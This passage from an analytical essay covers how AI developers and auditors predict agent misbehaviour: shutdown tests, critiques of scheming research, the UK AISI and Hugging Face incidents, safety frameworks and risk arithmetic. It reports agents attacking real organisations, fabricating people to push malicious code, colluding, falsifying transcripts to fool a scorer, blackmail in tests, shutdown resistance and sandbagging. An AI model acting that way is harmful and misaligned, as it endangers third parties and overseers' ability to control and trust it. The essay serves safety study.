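The disagreement is about whether developers can write constraints that hold in situations they did not foresee, and the evidence is mixed. Palisade also tried clearer instructions, but they did not eliminate resistance, and its wording worked less well than Rajamanoharan and Nanda's in the DeepMind test. Rajamanoharan and Nanda don't claim that their wording would work everywhere. Even in this test, 1,000 runs without a failure are compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 0.3 per cent.

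### A lesson from research on apes

In the 1970s, many researchers believed they had taught apes to use language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" when she saw a swan. Then the psychologist Herb Terrace recorded every session with his own chimpanzee, Nim, and counted what Nim signed. He found that the trainers were prompting the signs without realising it. Nim's longest sentence, 16 signs, repeatedly asked for an orange.

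Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, argue that research on scheming, the covert pursuit of misaligned goals, was repeating these mistakes. They criticise its reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory, and descriptions that credit models with beliefs and intentions on thin evidence. For example, GPT-4 is often said to have hired an online worker and lied to him to get past a CAPTCHA, but a researcher had suggested the hiring website and done the browsing for the model. Another study reported that models cheat at chess, but its definition of cheating included unexpected moves, which may simply have been bad ones. Summerfield and colleagues accept that o3 tried to rewrite the board in 74 per cent of games, but DeepSeek's R1 did so in only 8 per cent.

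They think the blackmail scene shows that models can produce harmful behaviour but is weak evidence of how often models would do so in ordinary use, because it closed off other ways of meeting the goal and put the model under strong pressure. They compare the model to an actor whose convincing performance as a gangster is little guide to how the actor behaves at home.

They also ask whether some experiments seem alarming mainly because of a frightening cover story. They think a model that wavers between finishing a task and shutting down is behaving much like one that has instructions to recommend dessert A but also learns that dessert B is better. If the second model sometimes recommends A and sometimes B, nobody calls this a threat to humanity.

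The objection about controls is weaker against the blackmail test, which had a version with neither pressure, and weaker still against Rajamanoharan and Nanda, who changed one thing at a time. The dessert comparison is a good argument against inferring a wish to survive. But unlike wavering over desserts, wavering over an order to stop is hazardous whatever the agent's reason. Rajamanoharan and Nanda similarly describe their result as evidence of accident risk rather than of a model pursuing its own agenda.

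A defender can also say that an existence proof is useful, because a company that runs an agent millions of times would want to know that some combination of pressures leads to blackmail, even if that combination is rare. Summerfield and colleagues could accept this, since they do not claim that scheming is impossible or even unlikely in future models. They object to assuming that a behavior is as frequent elsewhere as it is in a contrived scenario.

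### When a model suspects a test

A model may also behave differently in a test than in use because it can tell the two apart, an ability researchers call evaluation awareness. In one version of the blackmail scene, Lynch and colleagues told Claude Opus 4 to consider whether the situation was a test. It blackmailed the executive in 55 per cent of the runs where it said the situation was real, and in 6.5 per cent of those where it said the situation was a test. Both figures are well below the earlier 96 per cent, so the instruction itself seems to have changed the behaviour.

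If a model suspects a test in a share s of runs, then

measured rate = s × (rate when it suspects a test) + (1 − s) × (rate when it does not)

With Claude Opus 4's two rates and a hypothetical s of 0.8, the measured rate would be about 16 per cent. A tester who took this as the rate in real use would underestimate the risk by a factor of more than three, if the model's stated belief caused the difference between the two rates. That isn't certain, because the beliefs weren't assigned at random. For example, a model already leaning towards blackmail might have been more likely to describe the situation as real.

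Suspicion can also make behaviour worse. In the DeepMind shutdown test, Gemini often wondered whether getting round the shutdown was the real puzzle. It considered this in 33 per cent of the runs in which it failed to comply when it had no advance instruction, and in 89 per cent when it had been told to allow a shutdown. Rajamanoharan and Nanda compare this to an escape room in which a voice announces that taking the key will end the game. Most players would assume the announcement was part of the game.

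An experimenter could avoid the problem of self-selected beliefs by setting the belief from outside. *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* describes an attempt to do this by supplying facts that would make the blackmail scene seem real. The Qwen models rarely called the scene a test even without those facts, so there was little suspicion to remove.

Summerfield and colleagues object to the term "evaluation awareness". In a well-known study, models did better than chance at judging whether transcripts came from evaluations, but Summerfield and colleagues point out that an image classifier can tell indoor from outdoor scenes without knowing whether its own computer is indoors. They are right that sorting transcripts is not self-knowledge. But to predict behaviour, we only need to know whether signs of a test change what the model does, and a model could respond to such signs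 without mentioning them. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT-6 Astra* calls for auditing methods that go beyond reading a model's written reasoning.

### Tests that reached real people

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, noticed unusual data leaving a research system. According to UK AISI's *Incident Report*, researchers had run one cyber challenge 122 times with seven models. In ten of those runs, an agent had acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused, and UK AISI found no resulting harm.

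The published figures give this breakdown:

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Unsanctioned actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

That is about 21 per cent of runs for Mythos 5 and 3 per cent for Sol, but the runs were not independent. A single agent took most of the actions in one sustained effort, and one agent left accounts and instructions in public that later agents found and used. The nine runs may therefore be closer to one or two events that affected later runs than to nine separate decisions.

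The test conditions were also unusual. UK AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which are filters that block dangerous activity. OpenAI adds that the instructions named the networks the agents could attack and listed several systems as out of scope, but did not explain how the agents could use the open internet. In some runs, a faulty prompt also made the task look impossible to solve within its limits. The faulty prompt can't be the whole explanation, because some agents overstepped even when they had what they needed to solve the challenge properly.

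UK AISI concludes that the agents were trying to complete the task and that deception was a by-product. This is close to MIRI's picture of a persistent system that treats people as obstacles. But an agent might also have been playing a hacker in what it took to be a fictional exercise. UK AISI cannot yet say when the agents understood that they were dealing with real people, and describes its evidence so far as mixed. No agent tried to break out of the test environment, so the incident is little evidence of a drive to escape or survive.

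Two days after UK AISI's discovery, Anthropic disclosed that three of its models had broken into three real organisations during misconfigured tests, some of them as early as April. A misconfigured test makes the motive especially hard to determine, because an agent told to attack practice targets may attack a real system by mistake if one comes within reach. That would show a serious lack of caution, but not a willingness to harm anyone outside the exercise.

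### What the agents at Hugging Face were after

Investigators know much more about why the agents acted as they did in a larger incident earlier in July. OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a benchmark in which an agent must obtain a hidden answer by exploiting a specified weakness in a program. In an estimated 30 to 40 per cent of the programs, that weakness can't be used to reach the answer. About 1,200 agents that OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined an attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

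*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) examined about 1,300 transcripts over six days at OpenAI. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt at Redwood Research, an AI safety group. About 95 per cent of the agents ran on an unreleased research model and the rest on GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber classifiers off.

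The agents had already found a general way to work out the answers, so they did not need to steal them. They went looking for information about the automated scorer because they believed it would read their transcripts and reject any answer they had not obtained in the intended way. But OpenAI's scorer did not read the transcripts, and the agents could have received full marks by submitting the answers they had.

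So the attack depended on a mistake about the grading. To predict that mistake, an observer would have had to know what the agents had read about the benchmark, not just that they were competent and had goals.

To study motives more closely, the investigators had an AI system classify the reasons that 100 agents gave in the busiest hour for joining the attack. The categories overlap:

| Apparent reason for joining | Agents out of 100 |
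|---|---|
| Information about the scorer, or access to it | 97 |
| Solutions, or records of earlier attempts | 89 |
| Wider access to shared infrastructure or credentials | 66 |
| Exploring whatever turned up | 44 |
| An assignment from another agent | 25 |
| Helping other agents | 21 |

For around 60 of them, the main motive seemed to be understanding the scorer, and for roughly 30 it was finding solutions or other agents' records. These figures are rough because the investigators had no time to check the classifications in detail, and GPT-5.6 Sol, which made the classifications, had taken part in the attack.

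The theory that training produces a system that wants a high score fits best among the rival accounts. This is uncertain, because many of the agents had an impossible task, so those agents never had to choose between a genuine solution that would fail and a fake one that would pass. The 66 agents interested in wider access fit Bostrom's list of convergent means, since access would have been useful for many tasks.

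Other behaviour is harder to fit to that list. Some agents risked or ended their own runs so that others could learn something about the scorer. One still had some of its budget left and said its "gut" was against it, but apparently went ahead. This seems to be the opposite of what we would expect if survival is a convergent means. One explanation after the fact is that many of these agents thought they had already spoiled their own chances by seeing the answer, so they had little to gain from continuing. But agents also shared discoveries that brought them no benefit. One OpenAI researcher noted that training had taught agents to collaborate in certain cases, which could be the reason, though the investigators did not pursue it.

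The agents were equally inconsistent in applying ethical limits. They often acknowledged that the attack was outside their task but nearly always continued. One agent reasoned that it should join in because the task was impossible and its peers were taking part. Another declined to join because the activity was malicious. When an agent asked the others whether it could email a real researcher for access to data, one of them vetoed the idea as manipulation, and the first agent obeyed. In UK AISI's test, an agent did try to manipulate real people. At Hugging Face, none of the agents tried to alert a human, and the investigators found only three to six that considered it.

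### Two models that change places

Different tests do not rank GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September 2026, and its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol in the same order, as they should if a propensity to overstep were a fixed trait of a model. OpenAI simulated more than 54,000 internal coding tasks and found about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour with Astra as with Sol. Socket's *GPT-6 Astra Attempts Supply Chain Attacks Against Open Source Maintainers in Testing* reports that in another of OpenAI's tests, Sol went beyond the authorised target 48 per cent of the time and Astra never did.

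UK AISI found the reverse in a full simulation. A pre-release version of Astra completed an unrequested attack on out-of-scope software in 29.2 per cent of runs, compared with 6.3 per cent for Sol. The cyber classifiers were off, as in the July incident, so neither result shows how often the models would succeed with their usual safeguards on.

MIRI claims that the persistence that makes a system good at long projects also makes it resist interference. UK AISI's result fits this claim if Astra is the more capable model, but OpenAI's results go against it. The 29.2 per cent figure counts completed attacks, which take skill as well as willingness. If, for example, both models tried to attack in 30 per cent of runs, and Sol succeeded about one time in five and Astra nearly every time, the results would look much like UK AISI's even though the models were equally willing to attack.

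OpenAI says that evaluation awareness limits what its results show. Astra may recognise OpenAI's tests more easily than UK AISI's, or its training may have better covered situations like those in OpenAI's tests. A low rate in one setting may not carry over to the software company's own setting, even with the same model.

### Which predictions came first?

Palisade tested an old prediction that AI models would resist being shut down, and it held under some wordings of the instructions. The prediction did not include how often models would resist, which ones would, or that one clearer sentence in the instructions would reduce resistance to zero in 1,000 runs.

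The Hugging Face incident is a harder case because it gives little support to the theory of instrumental convergence, even though it is easy to explain that way afterwards. The agents gathered access, worked around restrictions and tried to alter the records of what they had done. But the theory would have explained their behavior at least as well, and arguably better, if they had worked alone, kept their discoveries to themselves and refused to end their runs.

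In *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, Cotra, one of the investigators, lists five things she had got wrong about the attack before the investigation. She had expected a few agents rather than hundreds, doubted that they were really sending each other messages, and thought they were trying to get answer keys. She had not expected them to make sacrifices for one another, or to put so much effort into falsifying their own transcripts. About 7 per cent of the transcripts showed signs of falsification. The agents were mostly trying to fool the automated scorer, and the investigators found very little reasoning about deceiving people.

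Cotra has also made a prediction that could still prove wrong. At the end of August 2026, she wrote that within six months frontier agents would probably be able to set up a covert, lasting operation inside an AI company. She thinks the attack was more than halfway from the known cheating of six months earlier to a full AI takeover, though one commenter doubted that most routes to a takeover would be available so soon. Her forecast extrapolates from the growing scale, ambition and cooperation seen in incidents, rather than from a result about what most possible agents would do.

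METR has documented dozens of other incidents across all the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR proposes that companies log such cases systematically and investigate the most serious ones to find out which motives were behind them and how training and the conditions of use produced those motives.

The incidents suggest that the coding agent is most likely to overstep when its task looks impossible, its access is wide, and it expects a score to depend on the result. This prediction is more specific than the one convergence alone provides.

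## How catastrophic-risk frameworks get from theory to a particular system

The software company can learn about its coding agent by trial and error because it would survive a few deleted tests, but nobody can study catastrophes that way. People who want to prevent them have to decide which systems need restrictions before anything goes wrong, and they rarely know what a system's goal is, how far it would go to achieve it, or what access it will have. Each framework for catastrophic risk substitutes something for these missing facts.

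### Lists of routes to harm

The simplest substitute is a list of the ways things could go wrong. In *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), Dan Hendrycks and colleagues trace catastrophes to four sources, each with its own kind of cause:

- Malicious use (an intentional cause): terrorists use AI to create a deadly pathogen.
- AI races (a structural cause): military or corporate competition rushes people into handing decisions to AI.
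- Organisational risks (an accidental cause): a developer with poor safety practices has a catastrophic accident.
- Rogue AIs (an internal cause): a system pursues goals nobody wanted, perhaps because it learned to exploit a flawed measure of success or because its goals drifted.

General theories of agency apply mainly to the last of these. In *TASRA*, Critch and Russell (2023) instead sort risks by accountability: whose actions lead to the harm, whether those actors are unified, and whether they act deliberately. They point out that most technical papers on such risks had focused on the misalignment of a single advanced system, which they consider only one source of risk among several.

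All four of the sources of risk that Hendrycks and colleagues describe can contribute to a single accident. Suppose a company sells software to hospitals, and its coding agent wipes a database of prescriptions. Investigators might find that an outsider had planted a malicious instruction in a software package, that managers had halved review time to keep up with competitors, that nobody had tested the backups, and that the agent had treated the database as an obstacle to its task.

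A taxonomy is useful here as a checklist. Managers who had worried only about rogue AI might never have tested the backups. But a taxonomy doesn't give likelihoods, and its four categories aren't necessarily equally likely. *The AI risk repository* (2024) catalogues many taxonomies, including Critch and Russell's. Reading them all would give the managers more risks to check for, but no better idea of which ones will happen.

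### Six premises and one number

Carlsmith tried to estimate how likely one of these routes is. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), he sets out a chain of premises about what will happen by 2070, and gives each a probability on the assumption that the earlier ones are true:

| Premise | Probability |
|---|---|
| It becomes possible and affordable to build AI systems that can plan, understand how they could gain power, and outperform the best humans at tasks such as research and strategy | 65% |
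| There are strong incentives to build and use them | 80% |
| It is much harder to build such systems so that they never seek power in unintended ways than to build ones that would, but still look attractive to use | 40% |
| Some systems in use meet situations in which they do seek power, with very damaging results | 65% |
| This power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
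| That outcome is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

Multiplying the six figures gives about 5 per cent. Carlsmith later raised his overall estimate to more than 10 per cent.

Carlsmith deliberately avoids assuming that AI systems maximise a utility function, but general theories of agency still affect his estimate, mostly through the third premise. The 40 per cent he gives it depends on how strong instrumental convergence is, which account of training is right, and how good alignment methods will become. A reader who accepts Thorstad's objections might put it at 4 per cent, which would lower the total to about half a per cent. The estimate also depends on assumptions that have no separate probability. *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (2023), which maps Carlsmith's premises onto its own list of claims, adds as a precondition that some systems will know they are AI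 systems and whether they are in training or in use. Anyone who doubts this has to lower one of Carlsmith's figures.

Small disagreements about the individual probabilities also add up. Raising each of the first five by ten percentage points brings the overall estimate to 12 per cent, while lowering each by ten points brings it to just under 2 per cent. Carlsmith acknowledges the difficulty and describes his figures as subjective probabilities for imprecise claims in an argument with many steps.

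A longer chain can also bias the result downward, because few people like to call a premise certain. Six premises at 80 per cent each give 26 per cent, and ten give 11 per cent. The chain covers only one route to catastrophe, so its total is not an upper limit on the risk from AI.

The word "some" in Carlsmith's argument matters most to the managers, because the argument can hold even if damaging power-seeking is very unlikely in any given deployment. If 1,000 deployments each had an independent 0.1 per cent chance of it, the chance of it happening in at least one would be about 63 per cent, close to Carlsmith's figure for the fourth premise. The managers could therefore accept all six of his probabilities and still think their own agent almost certainly harmless.

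### What makes a company act

AI developers need rules they can apply to a model they are about to train or release. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares the policies of twelve companies. Most of these policies set capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that would pose a severe risk without new safeguards. Eight policies include conditions for halting development.

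Anthropic's first Responsible Scaling Policy, from 2023, set out the safeguards required at each level of AI capability. According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, the company also committed to pausing if it couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before reaching the next level. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, arguing that if one careful developer paused, the others might set the pace of AI development.

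Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in force since July, has four thresholds. Two concern help with chemical and biological weapons, and another concerns the automation of research. The remaining one, for misaligned AI in high-stakes settings, depends on how AI systems are used as well as what they can do. It applies where people rely heavily on systems that have extensive access to sensitive assets and at least a moderate capacity to act on their own and deceive. These systems must also be plausibly able to carry out sabotage that would irreversibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe, "if directed toward this goal", but the threshold doesn't require evidence that they have the goal.

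The same model could therefore cross this threshold in one deployment and not in another. For now, Anthropic expects the threshold to matter mostly inside major AI companies, where a model could tamper with the training of its successors or with the evidence about their safety. The model behind the coding agent might cross the threshold there, but at the software company it has no comparable work to sabotage.

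A system's motives become relevant again once it crosses the threshold. Anthropic recommends that developers then make a strong argument that their systems *will not* carry out such sabotage. The argument could combine restricted access, monitoring, proof that the model lacks the necessary skill, and evidence that it has no propensity to deceive or sabotage. Anthropic makes this recommendation to the whole industry and expects to meet it, but doesn't guarantee that it will. It does commit to publishing a Risk Report every three to six months. For each threat model, the report has to cover the evidence on capabilities and behaviour, the safeguards, and the remaining risk, and explain whether the benefits justify that risk.

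OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) relies more on capability. OpenAI tracks an ability closely only if it could plausibly lead to severe harm, defined as the death or grave injury of thousands of people or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. The ability must also be measurable, and the harm must be new and either immediate or impossible to remedy. The three areas that qualify are biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model that reaches the High level in any of them needs safeguards before release, and one that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development.

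OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has no tracked category for misalignment. It lists the ability to carry out long sequences of actions without human direction as an area for further research. If a model with this ability also reaches High or Critical in a tracked area, the framework requires a report on safeguards against misalignment. The same research list includes the ability to survive, replicate, resist shutdown and acquire resources. Several of these abilities match Bostrom's convergent means, but OpenAI proposes to test whether a model has them, without assuming that it will use them. The commentary *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* welcomes the attention to misalignment during internal use, but calls the planned safeguards inadequate and criticizes OpenAI for not specifying how sure it has to be that they work.

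After the attack on Hugging Face, OpenAI announced that it was rewriting this framework because the old one no longer fitted the systems it was building. It was still using the old thresholds in September 2026, when *Path to Astra* classified Astra as the company's first model at the Critical level in cybersecurity. By November, its practice had also changed. *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) describes separate safety reviews for research, internal use and public release, each of which considers whether the protections are sufficient for the model's capabilities *and its access*. During training, when OpenAI knows least about a model's alignment, it keeps the model off the live internet, which reduces the harm the model can do, whatever its goals are.

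Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* also uses levels of capability. Version 3.1, from April 2026, has tracked levels, at which a model may pose significant risks, and critical levels, at which the risks may be severe. The 2025 edition took its approach to misalignment almost directly from the theory of instrumental convergence. Google DeepMind tried to detect when a model's instrumental reasoning could let it undermine human control if nobody added safeguards. It called these levels of instrumental reasoning exploratory and set no criteria for how much risk to accept. *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, an outside summary, reports that the newer version merges misalignment with the risks of automated AI research. This makes some sense, because a model that does much of a company's research has an unusually good opportunity to sabotage it.

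| Developer | What triggers action | How it treats misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Capability, and for misalignment also reliance and access | A separate threshold, after which the developer should argue that sabotage will not happen |
| OpenAI | Capability, with reviews in late 2026 that also consider access and stage of use | No tracked category, but extra safeguards for capable models that can act alone for long periods |
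| Google DeepMind | Capability | Merged with the risks of automated AI research |

Propensity matters less as a trigger. OpenAI comes closest to using it. If testers find that a model tends to undermine its safeguards, OpenAI's 2025 framework requires the safeguards to withstand that tendency.

### Is capability the right thing to measure?

Capability thresholds spare a developer the argument about motives. A model that can't help design a pathogen won't help a terrorist do so, whatever either of them wants. In probabilities,

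chance that the model causes the harm ≤ chance that it is able to

If testers can show that the coding agent's model can't break into a well-defended server, it doesn't matter for that harm whether the model is a schemer, a reward-seeker or an honest engineer. Developers can also set thresholds in advance, which makes it harder to find excuses once a profitable model is ready.

OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, and its president, Greg Brockman, later took this approach further. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), a Greek news report from December, describes their proposal for shared industry limits on how far AI may exceed human abilities. They argue that limits would be needed even if every system were fully aligned, because a system far more capable than people can understand could still slip out of human control.

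They propose to base the limits on perplexity, combined with other evaluations. Perplexity measures how well a model predicts text, and lower is better. A model that gives every correct next token a probability of one in eight has a perplexity of 8. To pass the first limit, a company would mainly have to show that it can still monitor its models. Perplexity is convenient because it doesn't require a view about what the model would do with its abilities, but it is only distantly related to any particular harm. According to InfoCom, OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, concedes that the figures are hard to compare between laboratories and miss improvements from step-by-step reasoning.

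The main weakness of capability thresholds is that they don't help once a model has passed them, because the inequality then gives an upper limit of 1. Developers may also be unsure whether a model has passed. Anthropic (2026) decided in February 2026 that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed a threshold for automating AI research, but admitted that ruling this out had become increasingly difficult and more subjective than it would like.

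Testers can't always separate capability from motive. A model might deliberately do badly on a test, which researchers call sandbagging, so a low score shows low ability only if the model was trying. OpenAI allows for this by requiring testers either to elicit the model's full performance or to assume a cautiously high figure. The second option is safe, but a developer that always uses it will restrict many harmless models.

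Misjudging a model's capability can also lead a developer to leave out other protections. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* that OpenAI was not monitoring the model that broke into Hugging Face, because it had underestimated what the model could do. OpenAI has since required monitoring for all reinforcement learning on models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol. The monitors sample every token and are meant to raise an alert within 30 minutes, which takes about 20 per cent more computing.

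The most important objection for the coding agent is that a threshold doesn't predict behaviour in use. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model trained for long tasks, during which staff observed new kinds of failure that the existing tests had missed. OpenAI suspended access. Persistence helps such a model solve hard problems, but it also gives the model more occasions to do something unwanted, which a test of ability can't measure. A wiped customer database could also ruin the software company, yet it would fall far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm.

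The wider evidence supports this objection. The International AI Safety Report 2026, an expert review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, describes an "evaluation gap" in which tests before release don't reliably predict how systems perform, or what risks they pose, in the real world. The report, published in February before the summer's incidents, also found that models had become more likely to distinguish tests from real use.

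Thresholds are still a reasonable way to decide which models deserve a closer look, particularly where one mistake could kill thousands of people, but they are a poor substitute for that look. Anthropic's new policy moves toward closer examination by using arguments in place of fixed levels. Anthropic acknowledges the drawback that developers may have very different ideas of what counts as a good risk assessment. Outsiders can also check whether a company paused at a threshold more easily than whether its argument was strong.

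### Scenarios and threat sources

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, gets closer to particular situations. It is a voluntary way for developers to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Developers who sign its safety and security chapter must write scenarios for the serious risks they identify, and they must always consider four risks, including loss of control. They look for the sources of each risk in a model's capabilities, propensities and affordances. The Code groups affordances with other features of how people use the model, such as human oversight.

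In one possible scenario, the coding agent's model can find and exploit weaknesses in software (capability). When it lacks a permission, it tends to look for another way to get access (propensity). A customer has given it access to a public registry of software packages (affordance). Facing a task it can't finish, it uploads a malicious package, and thousands of other companies install it.

Writing the scenario out like this turns a general worry into several measurable things. It also shows where a safeguard would help, since removing any one of the three elements stops this particular sequence. The scenario is not a forecast, though, and each added detail makes it more vivid but less likely, because models with all three traits can't be more common than models with any one of them.

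The Code applies to the model's developer, which has thousands of customers and doesn't know that one of them left an old administrator password in a configuration file. The developer's scenarios have to rely on assumptions about typical or careless customers. In May, OpenAI published a separate *Frontier Governance Framework* (2026) to explain how its practices fit the Code and a similar California law. According to the framework, OpenAI's assessments under these rules cover models released to the public and, in some cases, models used internally, where the risk is that a model gets around oversight.

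In China, the Shanghai AI Laboratory and the consultancy Concordia AI published a framework in the same month as the Code. It analyses each risk by deployment environment, threat source and enabling capability. It sets yellow lines as early warnings and red lines for risks that nobody should accept.

For the theft of customer data from the software company, the environment would include the agent's access to the database and the fact that no one reads the logs. The enabling capability might be copying data out without setting off an alarm. The threat source could be a dishonest employee, an outsider who hides instructions in a web page the agent reads, or the model itself.

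General theories of agency concern that third threat source. Instrumental convergence gives the analyst a reason to count the model as a possible threat. To rank it against the dishonest employee, the analyst would need evidence about this model's propensities and about the company's staff. The two frameworks overlap a lot, but an analyst using the Shanghai approach is less likely to forget that most known threats are human. The European one covers the model's tendencies more explicitly.

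### A safety case about sabotage

Safety-critical industries such as aviation and nuclear power use a more demanding tool, the safety case. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, define safety cases as structured, defensible arguments that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a given context. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) defines deployment as releasing a system to certain users or applying it to certain real-world tasks, so an argument that covers one group of users or one task may not cover another.

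Anthropic's reports on sabotage risk come close to safety cases about misalignment. The first, a pilot published in October 2025, covered Claude Opus 4. Its main conclusion was that there was a very low, though not completely negligible, risk of the model's own misaligned actions contributing substantially to a later catastrophe.

Two general claims support this conclusion. Anthropic was moderately confident that the model had no consistent and coherent dangerous goals, and that it couldn't reliably carry out complex sabotage without getting caught. Evidence for the first claim came largely from studying the model's behaviour, and for the second from testing the skills that sabotage would take. Anthropic didn't think these claims were sufficient on their own, so it also examined specific routes to harm, such as corrupting the training data of later models, and what stood in the way of each.

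The inference from good behaviour to the absence of dangerous goals is the step that depends most on theory. It holds only if a model with such goals would have revealed them in its behaviour. That is quite likely on the persona account of training, because a bad character would show in many small ways. A schemer, however, would behave well in exactly these tests. Ruling out a schemer therefore requires the second claim, that the model is not yet good enough at concealment. Researchers can test that claim more directly, but it will become less true as models improve.

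Treating the parts of such an argument as independent can understate the risk. Suppose, with invented figures, that there is a 5 per cent chance that a model has dangerous goals, a 10 per cent chance that it has the skill for serious sabotage, and a 10 per cent chance that monitoring would miss an attempt. Multiplying these gives 0.05 per cent. But a model that has dangerous goals and has still passed every test is probably good at hiding things. If the last two figures are 60 and 50 per cent for such a model, the result is 1.5 per cent, thirty times as much.

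Anthropic expects this problem to be worse at its threshold for automated research. By then AI systems may do much of the work behind the risk assessment, so a safety case would have to consider whether they had manipulated the evidence.

Other developers are at an earlier stage. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from September 2026, treats full safety cases as a goal and offers initial guidelines. Developers would keep tamper-proof records of what agents do, track whether models recognise tests, and set levels of test recognition that block further progress, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*. The guidelines apply only to reinforcement learning and don't cover what happens after the model reaches a customer.

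The software company would have to write the safety case for its own agent, which could be quite short for some harms. If the agent has no password for the customer database and no way to get one, the company can argue that it won't wipe the database, without making any claim about the agent's goals. Someone would still have to check for forgotten passwords and weaknesses in the server. The argument gets much harder if the company wants the agent to maintain that database, because the agent would then need access that could also let it wipe the data.

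## Estimating the risk of one deployment

If the coding agent has to maintain the customer database, the software company can't argue that the agent is unable to wipe it. The managers then need to know how often the agent is likely to do so. They can estimate this with a multiplication:

expected harmful events = runs × exposure × propensity × chance that the affordances permit the act × chance that nothing stops it

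A run is one task from start to finish. Suppose the company now offers the agent to its own customers, who give it a million tasks a month. The harm in question is that the agent gets into a database with a password nobody gave it and destroys data. With invented figures:

- In one run in 10,000, the agent lacks a permission it needs (0.0001).
- In 5 per cent of those runs, it looks for another way in (0.05).
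- In 20 per cent of those attempts, a working password is within reach (0.2).
- In half of those cases, no person or monitor stops it in time (0.5).

1,000,000 × 0.0001 × 0.05 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.5

The company should therefore expect one such event every two months on average. If the events are independent, the chance of at least one in a given month is about 39 per cent, and the chance of a year with none is about 0.25 per cent.

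The table changes one factor at a time and leaves the others alone.

| Factor | Change | Events a month | What a general theory of agency contributes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | Doubles to 2 million | 1 | Nothing |
| Exposure | Rises to 0.001 as customers assign harder tasks | 5 | Suggests which situations to count, such as a missing permission or a coming shutdown |
| Propensity | Falls to 0.005 after further training | 0.05 | A reason to check for the behaviour, but no figure |
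| Affordances | Falls to 0.02 after engineers delete old passwords | 0.05 | Suggests which kinds of access would serve many goals |
| Nothing stops it | Falls to 0.1 with a second monitor | 0.1 | A warning that the agent may try to avoid the monitor |

A tenfold cut in any factor has the same effect on the total, so the managers can start with whichever is easiest to cut. Deleting old passwords might take an afternoon, while only the developer can retrain the model. The company also knows some factors better than others. It can read the number of runs off its bill, but before testing, the propensity could plausibly be anywhere from 0.001 to 0.5, which would put the total anywhere from 0.01 to 5 events a month. No general theory narrows that range much, but a hundred trials would, since an agent with a propensity of 0.05 would make about five attempts.

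Each factor has to describe only the cases that remain after the earlier factors are applied. For example, a monitor that catches 90 per cent of all bad actions may catch a much smaller share of those in which an agent logs in with a valid password, because these actions look like ordinary work.

Published test scores often measure only one factor in a deployment's risk. In a test from OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the agent had to finish tasks without overwriting changes and data that the testers had deliberately put in its way. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 0.83 for avoiding overwrites and GPT-5.5 scored 0.88. To estimate how often Sol would destroy something in their own runs, the managers would also have to find out how often their tasks involve unsaved work that it could overwrite. They can't conclude from the score alone that the rate would be 17 per cent.

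### What a clean record shows

Suppose the engineers run the agent on 3,000 ordinary tasks and nothing goes wrong. If each run independently has a probability p of failure, the chance of n clean runs is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95 per cent upper bound is the value of p at which this chance drops to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n

For 3,000 runs, the bound is about 1 in 1,000. At a million runs a month, the clean test is compatible with up to 1,000 events a month. To lower the bound to one event a month, the engineers would need about three million clean runs, or three months of full use.

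The true rate may be far lower than the bound, which is not a best guess. But a test of this size gives little information about rates in the range that matters here. An agent that caused five events a month, ten times as many as in the example, would still pass it 98.5 per cent of the time.

The engineers can learn much more from 3,000 runs by testing a single factor. If they withhold a needed permission in every run and the agent never looks for another way in, its propensity to do so is at most about 0.001. If the other factors are right, that limits the harm to 0.01 events a month instead of 1,000. But the staged situation has to resemble the real one closely enough for the model to behave the same way in both.

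These calculations assume that the runs are independent. If the 3,000 runs consist of 30 tasks repeated 100 times each, and the agent's behaviour depends mostly on the task, the engineers have closer to 30 independent observations, and the bound is about 10 per cent.

Dependence between events also matters once the agent is in use. An average of 0.5 events a month could mean one event every two months, or 60 events on a single day once in ten years. Copies of one model may read the same faulty documentation and all make the same mistake on the same day. The company could restore one database fairly easily, but perhaps not 60 at once.

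A record with no failures is also evidence only about the conditions in which it was collected. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a warning that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings.

### Rare answers and rare requests

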